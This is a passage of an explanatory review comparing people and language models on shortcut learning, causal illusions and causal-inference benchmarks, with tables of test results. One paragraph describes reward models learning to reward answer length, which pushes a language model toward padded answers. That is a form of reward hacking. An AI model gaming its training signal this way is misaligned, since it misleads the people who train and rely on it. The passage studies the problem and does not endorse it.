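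In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a network trained on equal numbers of pictures in every category with one trained on many pictures of some things and few of others. The two networks based their answers on similar parts of the image for common categories, but on much less similar parts for rare ones. Wan and colleagues suggest that a few pictures of one thing often share a background, as when every speedboat is on the sea. Their evidence is indirect, because two networks can use different parts of a picture without either one relying on a misleading cue such as the background.

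The learning method matters too. The four older networks in the table all learned from the same photographs, yet the share of answers that followed the shape ranged from 17% to 43%. In the language experiment, a network that received each sentence's grammatical structure along with its words did better than two of the others in some cases where the rule failed. Even the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs remained 15 percentage points below people. That gap could come from the network's design, from differences in experience that the repainting didn't remove, or from the flaws in the test.

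Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching people and networks the same invented categories, such as two kinds of imaginary insect. Body shape would determine the kind, and colour would match the kind in 95% of the training pictures. Both groups would then classify insects whose colour and shape indicated different kinds. People would still expect shape to matter, but they would have no previous experience of these insects.

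People might not do well. Hamilton and Gifford's participants formed a false association even from statements that contained no correlation, and the colour of the insects would predict their kind very well.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models and more varied training have reduced the preference for texture. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that a very large image network matched human perception of shape and texture better than earlier models had. Gavrikov and colleagues cite work by Jaini and others in which classifiers built from image generators reached human levels. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also describes generative models as relying much more on shape than traditional image networks do. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks guided by language during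 training relied less on texture than standard ones.

The wording of the question also matters. By changing only the prompt, Gavrikov and colleagues moved the share of answers that followed shape from 49% to 72%, without a significant effect on accuracy. The model evidently had access to both cues, and the prompt influenced which one decided its answer. This fits the view that a system's errors depend partly on what it is asked, though even with the best prompt the model followed shape much less often than people do.

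Despite the progress on shape and texture, large networks can still rely on other shortcuts. The network in the Waterbirds experiment was large enough to fit its training images perfectly, but it still failed on new exceptions. DeGrave and colleagues found that making a network simpler did not help either. A network of any size can reduce its error by using a cue that predicts the label in nearly all the training data.

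In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that networks also rely on shortcuts when they predict a number instead of a category. In one experiment, a network estimated how far a handwritten digit had been turned, and each background colour usually went with a particular range of angles. The network's errors grew steadily as the true angle moved away from the usual range for the background colour. A network that named digits under the same conditions tended to fail outright on unusual combinations of digit and colour. Gradual errors may be harder to notice, since many of the answers are only slightly wrong.

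Poor results for a particular group are weaker evidence that a network relies on misleading cues. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, trained a standard network on intensive-care records. It was right for 80.0% of patients on average, but when patients were grouped by combination of race and gender, it was right for 72.1% in the worst group. The network may have relied on a misleading cue, or it may have seen too few patients from that group to learn what mattered for them.

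Models that handle both text and images can also give the wrong source too much weight. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes two such experiments. In one, models combined a statement and a picture that gave slightly different values for the same quantity. An ideal observer with each model's own error rates would have given the picture between 15% and 54% of the weight, depending on the model, but the models gave it between 1% and 49%. In the other, the picture showed something in an unexpected colour. The models mostly relied on the picture rather than on what is usual, but they reported the colour shown for only 64% to 79% of clear images. Without people's answers to the same questions, these figures cannot show whether models are more easily misled than people.

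It is also unclear how much step-by-step reasoning helps, because none of the comparisons with people included a model that reasons at length before answering. Gavrikov and colleagues told their models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. A language model that first wrote out who had paid whom might well avoid the word-overlap error, and current models are far more capable than the BERT of 2019. Reasoning seems less likely to help when an image network has already lost the information needed to correct a mistake.

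Models trained to predict human preferences, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training, could learn shortcuts as other networks do. Suppose people preferred the longer of two answers in 900 of 1,000 pairs because it was usually more complete. The scoring model could then learn to reward length, which is the easy cue, like the radio, instead of completeness, which is the harder rule. Training would then push the language model towards long answers even when the extra words added nothing. The robots mentioned earlier that learned their goals from people's preferences had a similar problem.

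## Do language models see causes in the same evidence more often than people?

Researchers can ask language models whether one thing causes another, as psychologists have long asked people, and the results so far are mixed. In one comparison, models saw a stronger link than people did between events that may have coincided by chance. In another, most models reasoned more accurately than students about causes stated in a story. When people and models had to find causes by experiment, the best model did better than the average adult, but the worst almost never worked out that it took two objects together to start a machine.

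### Rating a useless treatment

The pill task is the most direct test of causal illusions, and Carro and colleagues adapted it for language models in their 2025 follow-up. They generated 1,000 sets of medical records, each listing 20 to 100 patients, whether each had taken a treatment, and whether each had recovered. The treatment made no difference in any set, so the correct rating of its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, was always 0. Three models from 2024 rated every set ten times.

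| | Median rating | Mean rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 76 | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 33 | 20.5% |

The models rated invented treatments, such as "Glimber", a supposed cure for "Drizzlemorn disorder", at least as highly as established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever. For an established drug, a model might reasonably give more weight to its training data than to a few dozen records, but knowledge of real medicines does not explain the high ratings for invented ones.

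The models may have reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered and ignored the untreated ones. In one set, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, and so did 3 of the 6 who didn't take it. Both rates are 50%, so the medicine had no effect, but a model that looked only at treated patients would answer 50. Comparing the ratings across sets with different recovery rates would show whether the models did this.

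The order of the records could also mislead a reader. In the same set, the first 13 patients all took the medicine and recovered, while the last 13 all took it and did not recover. Carro and colleagues suggest testing whether early recoveries like these raise the ratings.

Some features of the test probably made the models look worse. The prompt described the medicine as something that could resolve the patients' crisis immediately, and it labelled a rating of 50 as "quite effective". The one-sided scale also inflated the averages. Carro and colleagues add that models may avoid extreme numbers, which on this scale would look like a causal illusion. The prompt also required the models to reply with only a number, so they had to tally four kinds of patient, in a list of up to 100, without writing anything down.

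No people rated these records, but participants in Ng and colleagues' study gave a useless cause average ratings of 43 and 57 on the same kind of scale. GPT-4o-Mini's average is higher than both figures, and the other two models' averages are lower. The two tasks differ too much to show whether models or people have the stronger illusion, but the averages don't support the idea that all three models have a much stronger one.

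### One event after another

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested whether language models reason post hoc, inferring that one event caused another because it came first. They further trained Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, on short texts stating which of 100 invented events, with names like "event10", came before others. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to three statements about a pair of events: that the first caused the second, that the second caused the first, and that neither caused the other.

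At first the model seemed to learn only the order of the words. When the training texts always had the form "X preceded Y", the model favoured "X causes Y" 93% of the time but the equivalent "Y is caused by X" only 2% of the time. Training texts of the form "Y followed X" reversed the pattern. Larger versions of Llama 2 showed the same effect.

Mixing the two forms in the training texts removed most of this effect and revealed post hoc reasoning. Every version of Llama 2 then concluded that the earlier event caused the later one more often than the one-third expected from guessing, and the largest did so most often. The models could also draw valid conclusions from the order of events. The smallest version correctly inferred 77% of the time that a later event had not caused an earlier one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

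This is weaker evidence of a fallacy than it seems, because the models' conclusion was true, although the order of events was not enough to establish it. The researchers had generated the texts from a hidden causal diagram and tested the models only on pairs in which the earlier event caused the later one. Training also affected the error. When Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements about which events did and did not cause each other, the model more often concluded that there was no link between the events in pairs those statements had not covered.

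Nobody gave the same texts to people, and Llama 2 is now several generations old. In a more recent study, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave the same three tasks to people and to nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2. They recruited 100 people for each task and had each model answer 100 times.

One task had two stories in which one event followed another. In the first, the reader hopes for a promotion. The day before the decision, the reader notices that the boss and a coworker are emailing each other much more than before, and the reader then doesn't get the promotion. In the second, the families of the owners of three local construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast. All three companies later raise their prices, and the reader, who owns shares in one, makes a lot of money. Participants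 rated how far the events might be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 labelled "uncertain".

One of the other two tasks was a choice between two groups of animals, and the other was between two companies. The table gives the results of all three tasks.

| | Average rating of the link (1 to 7) | Chose the smaller group | Chose the smaller company |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.34 | 46% | 40% |
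| GPT-3.5 | 4.44 | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.89 | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 5.54 | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.24 | 12% | 43% |
| Five open models | 4.14–6.46 | 11–32% | 23–66% |
| Average of the nine models | 5.37 | 15% | 31% |

Eight of the nine models rated the links in the stories higher than people did, most of them much higher. Newer models were no more cautious, since GPT-5.2 gave higher ratings than the much older GPT-3.5. Mai and colleagues got similar ratings from four of the models when they added eight more stories, including one in which a restaurant fails a hygiene inspection soon after a competitor talks to the inspector.

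However, a higher rating isn't necessarily worse. Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the answer the evidence supports, but the stories are fictional, so nobody knows the true answer. When three competitors meet and then all raise their prices, price-fixing is a reasonable suspicion, and a careful reader might well answer 6. The question was also whether the events "may be connected", and a person can say yes without claiming that one caused the other.

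Other versions of the stories are a better test of whether the models read too much into them. In one version, the decision about the promotion came before the emails, which counted against a causal link. Another included direct evidence for a link, such as records that the coworker had influenced the decision.

| | Evidence against a link | Original story | Direct evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|---|
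| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models took the evidence into account, but three of them rated the original stories almost as highly as the versions with direct evidence, which suggests that they needed little evidence to infer a link. People did not read these versions, so their ratings might have followed the same pattern at a lower level or shown a larger gap between the original stories and those with direct evidence.

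The models' ratings also depended on their instructions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced their average rating from 24% to 11% above people's. In a separate test, Mai and colleagues told three open models to outline other explanations, weigh the evidence for and against, and avoid overconfidence. Ratings fell by 17% to 26%, and two of the three models then gave lower ratings than people, who had not received these instructions.

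### Choosing between two groups

The animal task reuses the numbers from Hamilton and Gifford's experiment, with 18 good acts and 8 bad ones for the larger group, and 9 good and 4 bad for the smaller. Participants read about animals such as a squirrel who shares his winter nuts with an elderly turtle, then say which group they would like a teammate from. The company task works the same way, with 16 good and 8 bad reports about one company, and 8 good and 4 bad about the other.

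Because the proportions are equal, Mai and colleagues treat choosing the smaller group half the time as neutral and count any significantly lower rate as an illusion. By that standard, people did well with the animals, while the models did badly.

The standard is doubtful, because equal proportions in two samples of different sizes do not imply equal expected rates for the groups. Costello and Watts used Laplace's rule of succession to defend the people in such experiments, and it applies here too. The rule starts by assuming that every possible rate is equally likely (a uniform prior). It gives an expected rate of good behaviour of 19/28 (0.679) for the larger group and 10/15 (0.667) for the smaller.

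The larger group's advantage is only about one percentage point, but participants had to choose one group, so somebody who wanted the best-behaved teammate should choose the larger group every time. On this reasoning, the ideal rate of choosing the smaller group is 0% instead of 50%, and the models' 15% is closer to it than people's 46%. The same reasoning applies to the companies, where the expected rates are 0.654 for the larger and 0.643 for the smaller.

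This shows that the models' choices could be rational, but it doesn't show that the models made them for a rational reason. Mai and colleagues ran a control that helps to check this, removing two of the larger group's good acts so that it had 16 good and 8 bad, slightly worse than the smaller group's 9 and 4. The four models tested on this version chose the smaller group only 22% to 35% of the time. In the equivalent version with companies, three of the four still preferred the larger company, although it now had the worse record.

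A uniform prior cannot justify these choices, but a stronger prior might. Using a uniform prior is like starting with one good act and one bad act already on record for each group. Somebody who expected most groups to be about half good might start with three of each:

| | Share of good acts | Expected rate, starting with 1 and 1 | Expected rate, starting with 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, larger group (18 of 26) | 0.692 | 0.679 | 0.656 |
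| Original, smaller group (9 of 13) | 0.692 | 0.667 | 0.632 |
| Control, larger group (16 of 24) | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.633 |
| Control, smaller group (9 of 13) | 0.692 | 0.667 | 0.632 |

With the stronger prior, the larger group is still ahead in the control, but by less than 0.2 percentage points. For the companies, the control compared 14 good and 8 bad reports with 8 good and 4 bad. The larger group would be ahead there only if the prior were stronger still, equivalent to more than four reports of each kind.

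More likely, the number of good acts influenced the models. In their explanations, some of them often treated having more positive statements as a sign of a better group. When two groups of animals had the same number of statements but different proportions of good ones, all four models usually chose the better group. They could therefore use proportions, but a difference in group size tended to outweigh them. Proportions still had some effect when the sizes differed, since removing two good acts raised GPT-5.2's choice of the smaller group from 12% to 31%.

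Mai and colleagues did not run the control with people. People might have switched to the smaller group once it was better, or they might have kept choosing each group about 50% of the time, as they would with no clear impression of either. The control therefore suggests that models can be swayed by the amount of evidence, but not that they are swayed more than people are.

A preference for one group is at most an illusory correlation. Only one of the three tasks, the one with the stories, is about causes.

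### When the causes are already known

Language models did better than people in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026). The researchers gave more than 20 models the questions that 48 New York University students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question described two independent causes of a single effect, a structure called a collider, in a story about the economy, the weather or society. Participants read which of the variables were present, then estimated the probability of another on a scale from 0 to 100.

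People tend to make two mistakes with colliders, which are effects with more than one cause. Suppose that either heavy rain or a burst pipe can flood a cellar, and that rain does not burst pipes. If the cellar is flooded, a burst pipe is a likely explanation. If you then learn that it rained heavily, the rain may be enough to account for the flood, so a burst pipe becomes less likely. This drop in probability is called explaining away, and one of the mistakes is that people usually lower their estimates too little.

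The other mistake happens when nobody has looked in the cellar. Heavy rain is then no evidence about the pipes, so news of it shouldn't change the estimated probability of a burst pipe. Changing the estimate anyway is called a Markov violation. People often raise it, as if two possible causes of the same effect must also occur together.

Most models avoided both mistakes. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same questions, found explaining away in 27 of 30 models, some of them versions of GPT-5 with different settings. In 24 of the 30, it was stronger than in people, whose estimates fell by only about 9 points. Eight models showed Markov violations when they answered immediately, and reasoning step by step reduced the violations in most of the eight. OpenAI's o3 showed no Markov violations, and its explaining away was as strong as the norm requires.

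To see why the models did so well, it helps to know how Dettki and colleagues described the answers mathematically. They assumed that each stated cause produces the effect with some probability, m, and that causes the story does not mention produce it with probability b. If n of the stated causes are present and equally strong, the probability of the effect is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

because the effect is absent only if every possible cause has failed to produce it. The researchers then looked for the values of b and m that best fitted each model's answers, and did the same for people.

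To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose rain and a burst pipe are each present half the time. The table shows what a perfect reasoner would conclude about the pipe under two sets of assumptions.

| | Cellar flooded, no rain | Cellar flooded, heavy rain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong causes (m = 0.9), few others (b = 0.05) | 95% | 52% | 43 points |
| Weaker causes (m = 0.5), many others (b = 0.4) | 64% | 55% | 9 points |

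In the first row, for example, a flood without rain has probability 0.905 if the pipe has burst and 0.05 if it has not. The chance that the pipe burst is therefore 0.905/(0.905 + 0.05), or 95%.

Models that showed strong explaining away and no Markov violations gave answers that fitted values like those in the first row, with b at most about 0.1 and m at least 0.75. These models treated the causes in the story as nearly the whole explanation. People's answers fitted weaker causes and more outside influences. Dettki and colleagues suggest that people allowed for causes the story did not mention.

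That would not be a mistake, because a perfect reasoner who expects many other causes would lower the estimate by only 9 points (second row), about as much as people did. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that the questions never specified whether to consider other causes or how strong the stated ones were, so no single number was correct. People's weak explaining away is therefore poor evidence that they reason worse.

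Markov violations are harder to excuse. Other possible causes of a flooded cellar give no reason to link rain to burst pipes. A hidden common cause of both would be a reason, but the stories presented the two as independent. Most models did reason better than the students on this point.

Many models lost some of their advantage when the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the questions. They showed less explaining away and more Markov violations, though still fewer violations than people. Reasoning step by step mostly restored their performance, and the added sentences hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The students saw only the original questions, so we don't know how much the irrelevant sentences would have distracted them.

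These questions also don't test whether participants infer causation from correlation. Participants learned from the story what caused what, and had to work out the probabilities that followed. A model could do this perfectly and still treat every correlation as causal.

### Finding causes by experiment

People and models had to discover the causes for themselves in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026). They saw four objects and a machine that switched on when certain objects were on it, and they could test any combination as often as they liked. They then had to say which objects mattered, and whether any one of those was enough to start the machine or all were needed together. The task is based on the toy machines that psychologists use to study how young children learn about causes.

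Of the study's 306 adult participants, 102 ran their own experiments. The table compares those 102 people with six models. An answer counted as correct only if both the objects and the rule were right.

| | All needed together | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
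| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

When any one object was enough, testing the objects one at a time revealed the answer, and most adults and models found it. When two objects had to be together, no single object started the machine. This version can be solved in five tests by putting all four objects on the machine and then taking away one at a time, because the machine stops only when a necessary object is missing. Adults who solved it took about 11 tests on average, and GPT-5 took about 10.

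Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally stay below the "top" human participants when the objects have to be together. But they chose those participants, six for each rule, from the people who had solved the puzzle, so the group's success rate had to be 100%. GPT-5 did better than the full group of adults who experimented. Its lead is somewhat uncertain because its 24 attempts covered only six arrangements of the machine, four times each.

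Results from the other 204 adults show how much people gain from experimenting. One group watched tests that somebody else had chosen. When the objects had to be together, 45% of this group identified the right ones, compared with 69% of those who ran their own tests. Another group proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% identified the right objects. This supports Pearl's idea that people learn about causes by acting on things and seeing what happens. GPT-5 also chose its own tests and used the results well, so the findings don't support the idea that machines cannot do the same.

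Many of the weaker models did well only when any one object was enough. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this pattern in models of different families and sizes. The models tended to conclude that any one cause was enough, even when the evidence supported the need for several causes together equally well or better. Their conclusions were closer to those of adults, who have the same bias, than to those of young children, who do not. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned this bias from text written by adults. The researchers reduced it by having a model list possible explanations and eliminate those the evidence contradicted.

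Models share this bias with adults, which is a reason to expect similar errors from both rather than more from one. The error also differs from mistaking correlation for causation, because someone who thinks one object would start the machine alone, when it takes two, has found a real cause but misunderstood how it works.

Such errors arise partly because people and models often test an idea by looking for cases that fit it. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. Many people guessed something narrower, such as numbers going up by two, and then proposed sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules and so could not show that the guess was wrong. Only six people got the rule right the first time they announced one, although 21 found it eventually.

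In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a similar game with a variety of rules. All of them proposed more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that contradicted it. Success rates ranged from 6% for a small model that answered immediately to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that proposed more sets that contradicted their guess tended to find the rule more often. Advice that psychologists had developed for people, such as trying the opposite of the last example, raised the average success rate of the models that reasoned before answering from 42% to 56%.

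Chow and colleagues' participants did something similar when they gave the useless drug to most of their patients. The resemblance suggests that some causal illusions begin with a poor choice of what to observe. Wason's success rates are not comparable, though, because his participants had a single rule to find and worked under different conditions.

Newer models have solved the basic version of the machine task. Alderete and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three and with five objects, and it was right every time under both rules. The instructions named both rules in advance, so the model did not have to infer that several objects might be needed together.

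The researchers then made the task harder by changing the rule without warning after the machine had switched on three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer in 96 of 110 attempts. It was right in 79 of the 81 attempts in which it saw the machine switch on again after the change. Most of its mistakes came from stopping too early to notice the change.

The task was even harder when the right objects started the machine only 70% of the time. Accuracy was then between 73% and 77%, and extra software that guided the model through the experiment did not help. No people were tested on this version, which is the closest to ordinary evidence about medicines or crime, where causes don't always produce their effects.

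### Why the results differ

The models may have rated the two stories highly and reasoned well about colliders for the same reason. They seem to have treated the causes in the text as nearly the whole explanation. That produces strong explaining away when the stated causes of flooded cellars are rain and burst pipes. It also makes a coworker's emails look important when they are the only possible reason given for a lost promotion. A person who remembers that promotions fall through for many other reasons would rate the emails lower and also show weaker explaining away, as people did in the two studies.

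Nobody has tested this explanation, though it would be easy to test. The researchers could add to the story that 40 people had applied for two positions. If people already allow for such possibilities, their ratings should hardly change, while the models' ratings should fall. The explanation is also consistent with the drop in ratings when Mai and colleagues asked models to consider other explanations. However, it does not explain the models' ratings of useless treatments, because those records listed patients who had recovered without treatment, and the models still gave the treatment credit.

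It also matters whether models can reason before they answer. Carro and colleagues allowed their models to reply only with a number, and those models did badly on a problem that takes a few lines of arithmetic. Reasoning step by step brought models' answers closer to people's in the stories and reduced most of the Markov violations in the collider questions. A model that can avoid the error by reasoning step by step may still make it when a user asks for a quick answer.

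Models differ more from each other than they typically differ from people. With objects that had to be together, success ranged from 4% for DeepSeek-chat to 92% for GPT-5, with adults in between. In the stories, one model gave lower ratings than people and several gave much higher ones. This variation would make sense if the error depends on how developers train a system. It also makes an average over nine or twenty models a poor guide to any one of them.

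However, GPT-5.2 rated the ambiguous stories higher than most older models did, even as models came to solve the machine task almost perfectly. Developers can train a model to find causes by experiment because those problems have correct answers. The stories have none, so better reasoning need not make a model more cautious about them.

The most useful comparison would give people and models the same table, showing either no correlation or a confounded one, and ask both whether one thing caused the other. None of these studies did that. The newest model they compared with people is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI introduced in December 2025. Carro and colleagues have published their 1,000 sets of records, so researchers could show them to a hundred people and to a current model. Both should have room to count the patients before answering on a two-sided scale.

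## Do language models hold back when the data do not support a causal claim?

Language models have become much better at recognising when statistics do not support a causal conclusion, especially when asked directly. Many still give an answer when the task implies that one exists, such as when a user asks for the size of an effect or a simple summary of a study. Social scientists often overstate causes too. By 2024, more than 60% of their articles based on data from a single point in time described the results in causal language. There are no human scores for the statistical tests described below, so the best human comparisons come from how people report research.

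### Deducing causes from a list of correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, introduced a test called Corr2Cause, with more than 200,000 questions. Each question names between two and six variables by letters, so remembered facts are no help. It lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim, and the model must say whether the claim follows. A typical question might contain this information:

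- A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and C correlates with D.
- A is independent of B.
- A is independent of D given C, and B is independent of D given C.
- Claim: C directly causes D.

"Given C" means once the value of C is known. The question also excludes other variables, so there is no hidden confounder. The PC algorithm, the causal discovery method introduced earlier, solves the problem in four steps.

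1. Draw a link between every pair of variables, then erase the link between any two that are independent, with or without knowledge of a third. This leaves A–C, B–C and C–D.
2. Look for colliders. A and B both have a link to C, yet they are independent of each other when C is unknown. If C caused either of them, they would correlate. Both must therefore cause C, which gives A → C ← B.
3. Work out the direction of the remaining link. If D caused C, then C would be a collider for A and D, and knowing C would make them correlate. The list says that A and D are independent given C, so C must cause D.
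4. Check the claim in every diagram that is still possible. Only one is left, and C directly causes D in it, so the answer is yes.

Now suppose the question never mentioned B. C and D would correlate as before, but three diagrams would fit the list: A → C → D, A ← C → D and A ← C ← D. In the last, D causes C, so the answer is no, meaning that the claim does not follow, though it may be true. A model that answers yes has drawn a causal conclusion that the correlations do not support.

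All 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested did badly. A model could get 85% of the questions right by always answering no, so the researchers scored the models' yes answers by F1, the combined measure described earlier. The best score was 33.4 out of 100, from a version of BART, a fairly small network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 scored 29.1. One version of GPT-3 scored 26.4 by answering yes to every question.

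Fine-tuning on Corr2Cause questions raised the best model's score to 94.7. The score fell to 67.9 when Jin and colleagues renamed the variables, so that A became Z and B became Y, and to 55.5 when they instead reworded the claims without changing the meaning. The model had evidently learned the style of the questions, in addition to anything it had learned about causes.

Renaming also made the model too cautious about claims that one variable caused another indirectly. It recognised 94% of the valid claims before the change but only 30% afterwards, when 91% of its yes answers to such claims were still correct.

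Models that reason at length before answering do much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, explained the four steps to two such models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, either in a single prompt or with a separate prompt for each step. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores and the share of valid claims in the test.

| | F1 | Valid claims recognised | Unsupported claims accepted |
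|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 26.4 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29.1 | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 | 82% | 13% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 | 63% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.8 | 88% | 6% |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 | 78% | 1% |

GPT-4 accepted about a third of the unsupported claims, and o3-mini with four prompts accepted about one in 70. Some of that improvement came from the prompts, which gave o3-mini a method, while GPT-4 had to find its own. The results show that a model can reliably apply the rules of causal discovery when it is told which ones to use, but they don't show that it would think to use them on its own.

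Roy and Parbhoo's combination of a 2026 language model, GLM-5.1, and a separate program scored 93 on Corr2Cause. They averaged the score over six types of claim, so it isn't strictly comparable with those in the table, and it reflects the program as well as the model. Even so, these gains are hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle such questions, whether or not the theorem Roy and Parbhoo offered explains the earlier failures.

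Jin and colleagues compared language models with random guessing, not with people. Working out a diagram of six variables from a list of independencies is a task for specialists, so untrained volunteers might well do no better than GPT-4 did.

### Traps in the data

Real data do not come with a list of independencies. Besides renaming a drink, Du and colleagues built a benchmark called CausalPitfalls, which they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It gives models tables of simulated data that contain well-known statistical traps. One of these is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses when an analyst divides the data into groups. Here is an example with invented numbers:

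| | Took the drug | of whom recovered | No drug | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Old | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

Within each age group, the drug lowers the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. Overall, the rate is 20 points higher among patients who took the drug than among those who didn't, because most of those who took it were young, and young people recover more often anyway. Half the patients are young, so if age is the only confounder, 55% would recover if everyone took the drug and 65% if nobody did.

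The benchmark has 15 challenges of this kind, each with five questions. The easiest question names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. The models either answered directly from the data or first wrote a program to analyse them.

The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 41% of the marks when it answered directly and 43% when it wrote a program. Writing a program helped much more with confounding and selection, the traps closest to the textbook error, where o4-mini's score rose from 41% to 62% and GPT-4.1's from 17% to 47%. Arithmetic was therefore part of the difficulty, as it may have been for the models that had to rate useless treatments without writing anything down.

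Removing the hints lowered scores sharply. Without a program, o4-mini earned 61% of the marks on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. With a program, it earned 57% and 33%. This suggests that the models often failed to look for a confounder unless someone mentioned one, which most users would not do.

However, a low mark does not always mean that the answer contained a false causal claim. For Simpson's paradox, an answer received full marks only if it acknowledged the confounder, described the relationship within the groups and rejected the overall figure. A brief answer could therefore lose marks for omissions, which are probably more common when the question calls for less detail.

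Du and colleagues also gave models real data on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether they showed a bias in favour of men. All the models they tested went wrong, either by attributing the difference in success rates to gender or by suggesting Simpson's paradox. The paradox was not present, because women had not disproportionately applied in the more competitive disciplines. No discipline showed a statistically significant bias after correcting for multiple comparisons.

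The figures come from a 2015 paper by Romy van der Lee and Naomi Ellemers, who drew a similar conclusion and stated in the title that gender contributes to success in winning grants. The models could have been repeating that conclusion from their training text. There could also be a small bias overall even though no single discipline showed a significant difference, so the safest answer was that these data could not settle the question.

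Three doctoral students in statistics graded 150 of the models' answers to check the marks GPT-4o had given. Their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum mark. The students did not take the test. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since taken a harder test of restraint.

### Declining to answer

In CausalDS, by Leban and colleagues, an agent can score on some questions only by declining to answer. The agent receives a short story and a table of data, and can write and run programs but cannot use the internet. The researchers know which effects are identifiable because they generated the data from a causal model, which the agent never sees.

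In one of the stories, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields. Their decision also depends on how easily water passes through the soil, which nobody has measured and which also affects erosion. Irrigated and unirrigated fields therefore have different soil, so comparing their erosion mixes the effect of irrigation with that of the soil. No adjustment can separate the two because the soil data are missing.

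The subsidy partly solves the problem. Statisticians call it an instrument, because it changes how much farmers irrigate and does not affect erosion in any other way. Comparing fields with high and low subsidies can show the effect of irrigation on farms where the subsidy changed the decision. Estimating the average effect on all farms requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere. CausalDS makes no such assumption, so an agent that has to estimate the average effect should abstain.

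Leban and colleagues gave twelve agents two exams, three times each. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, with a mix of problems modelled on real studies. The hard exam has 200, most of them with badly measured data. The table shows how often eight of the agents were right across questions that either had a definite answer, such as yes or no, or called for abstention. The abstention columns cover only cases where the agent should have abstained or did abstain.

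| | Realistic exam, all such questions | Realistic exam, abstention | Hard exam, all such questions | Hard exam, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 95.8% | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 60.4% | 65.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 72.5% | 69.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 48.0% | 83.9% | 83.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 45.8% | 73.0% | 67.2% |
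| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 52.1% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 29.1% | 47.4% | 35.2% |

The other four agents scored between GPT-6 Astra and Gemma in every column. On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra never answered when it should have abstained, and it abstained needlessly only about once in every three attempts at the exam. This is strong evidence that a language model can recognise when data do not support a causal conclusion. On the realistic exam, most of the other agents answered between a fifth and two-thirds of the questions on which they should have abstained.

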